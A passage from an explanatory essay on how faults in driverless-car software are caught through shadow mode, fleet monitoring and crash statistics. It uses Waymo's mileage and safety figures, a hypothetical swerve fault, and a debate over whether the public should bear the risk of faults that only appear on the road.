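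In shadow mode, the new software runs in the car on live sensor data while other software or a human driver stays in control. Developers record what the new software would have done. Tesla announced in 2016 that its cars would do this while their owners drove. For the invented car, a log entry such as "estimate 0.6, swerve right, no lane check" would expose the fault without the car leaving its lane.

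Shadow mode is weak on the third condition for detection, that the error affects the car's behaviour. The new software's commands have no effect, so developers have to simulate what would have happened after the swerve. The situations that arise also depend on who or what is driving. If the old planner brakes early, the collision estimate seldom rises, so a new planner that brakes later will look harmless in shadow mode and will cause extra emergencies only when it takes control.

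Fleet monitoring looks for failures in the software driving the cars, using automatic alerts, calls to remote assistants and reports from passengers or police. Waymo reacted quickly to the flood, imposing restrictions the same day. The first construction-zone entry was on 11 April, but the committee meetings that led to freeway restrictions began on 20 April, after five more entries. The recall report does not state when Waymo learned of the first entry.

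Monitoring, like testing, depends on how failure is defined. An alert for collisions would have missed all 11 times that robotaxis entered closed lanes in the autumn. For the hypothetical car, a useful alert would flag every emergency swerve for review, including those that ended safely.

### How many weeks a fleet needs

Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). The company's published totals are consistent with this, rising from more than 220 million miles at the end of March to over 270 million at the end of June, or nearly 4 million a week. If every car in such a fleet had the swerve fault, the fleet would run the emergency routine an average of 0.4 times a week.

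| Miles per week | Average wait for an emergency swerve | 95% chance of an emergency swerve | 95% chance of a swerve at a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million (whole fleet) | 2.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 150 weeks |
| 200,000 (5% of the fleet) | 50 weeks | 150 weeks | 3,000 weeks |

A large fleet therefore encounters the trigger within weeks, which no fleet could do when Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016. These waiting times hold only if the fault stays in the software throughout, because an update can restart the count.

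The danger to cyclists during the search depends mainly on how good the monitoring is. If a reviewer examines the first emergency swerve and the developer switches the routine off at once, the chance that a car swerves at a cyclist is 5%. If the developer takes two weeks to react, the fleet will make another 0.8 swerves on average, and that chance rises to about 9%. If the monitoring detects only collisions, the swerves will continue until a car hits someone.

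Running the routine on fewer cars at first reduces the harm done between discovery and repair, but it does not reduce the 5%, because the first swerve is equally dangerous whether it comes after two weeks or a year. With 5% of the fleet, the two-week delay would add only 0.04 swerves.

### What crash rates can show about rare triggers

Waymo reported in September 2026 that over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 crashes, according to Waymo's safety data, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had about three.

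These are the company's own comparisons, but independent research has reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo did not open to the public there until 2025, so its Austin mileage in the study was probably small.

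The record also puts an upper limit on the harm from all rare faults combined. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles imply, with 95% confidence, an underlying rate below one per 35 million miles. That limit covers every cause, including faults nobody has found. It assumes that the miles are comparable, though they came from many software versions and, as Quartz (2026) notes, from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Applying the limit to freeways, or to a new city with different weather, would be unsafe.

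Crash rates are much less informative about any single fault. Over 271 million miles, the swerve fault would send a car at a cyclist 1.4 times on average. Even if each cyclist were seriously injured, Waymo's three serious crashes would become four or five, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 95% to about 92%. Nobody could tell from the total that the fault was there. Failures that cause no crash do not affect the figures, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still keep driving into closed lanes.

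### Who bears the risk

If some faults appear only in use, developers have to learn about them from cars already on the road. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposing views on whether that is acceptable. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared their record to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well. More than 39,000 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes the year before. A critic who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* replied, in effect, that regulators would halt a drug trial that had caused so many deaths and injuries, and that the makers could not defend it by saying that people would have died anyway.

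Waymo's figures support the neurosurgeon's argument on the number of injuries. Waymo calculated that its fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If a fleet of that size had the swerve fault, one of its cars would swerve at a cyclist about once in 50 weeks, while the fleet would prevent about 44 serious-injury crashes in that time. Keeping the fleet off the road until nobody could find another fault would probably lead to more injuries than the fault would cause.

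But that comparison depends on the fault being an unavoidable part of running the fleet, and a developer can remove this one with little effort. One simulated run with the estimate set to 0.6 would expose it, if the oracle required a lane check. The benefits of deployment justify accepting only the faults that remain after such tests.

The drug comparison is also inaccurate about when trials stop, which depends on how treated patients fare against a control group, not on deaths alone. By that standard, Waymo's trial should continue. The comparison is more convincing on consent and supervision. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and an independent board often monitors the results. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but cyclists and road workers have not agreed to take part, and the developer does most of the monitoring. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report of its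 San Francisco crash. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Regulators can restrict part of a fleet's operations without stopping the whole fleet. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless operations on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where workers were present. Waymo had reported no collisions from those entries. The ban still allowed the cars to run on city streets, where most of their good safety record comes from.
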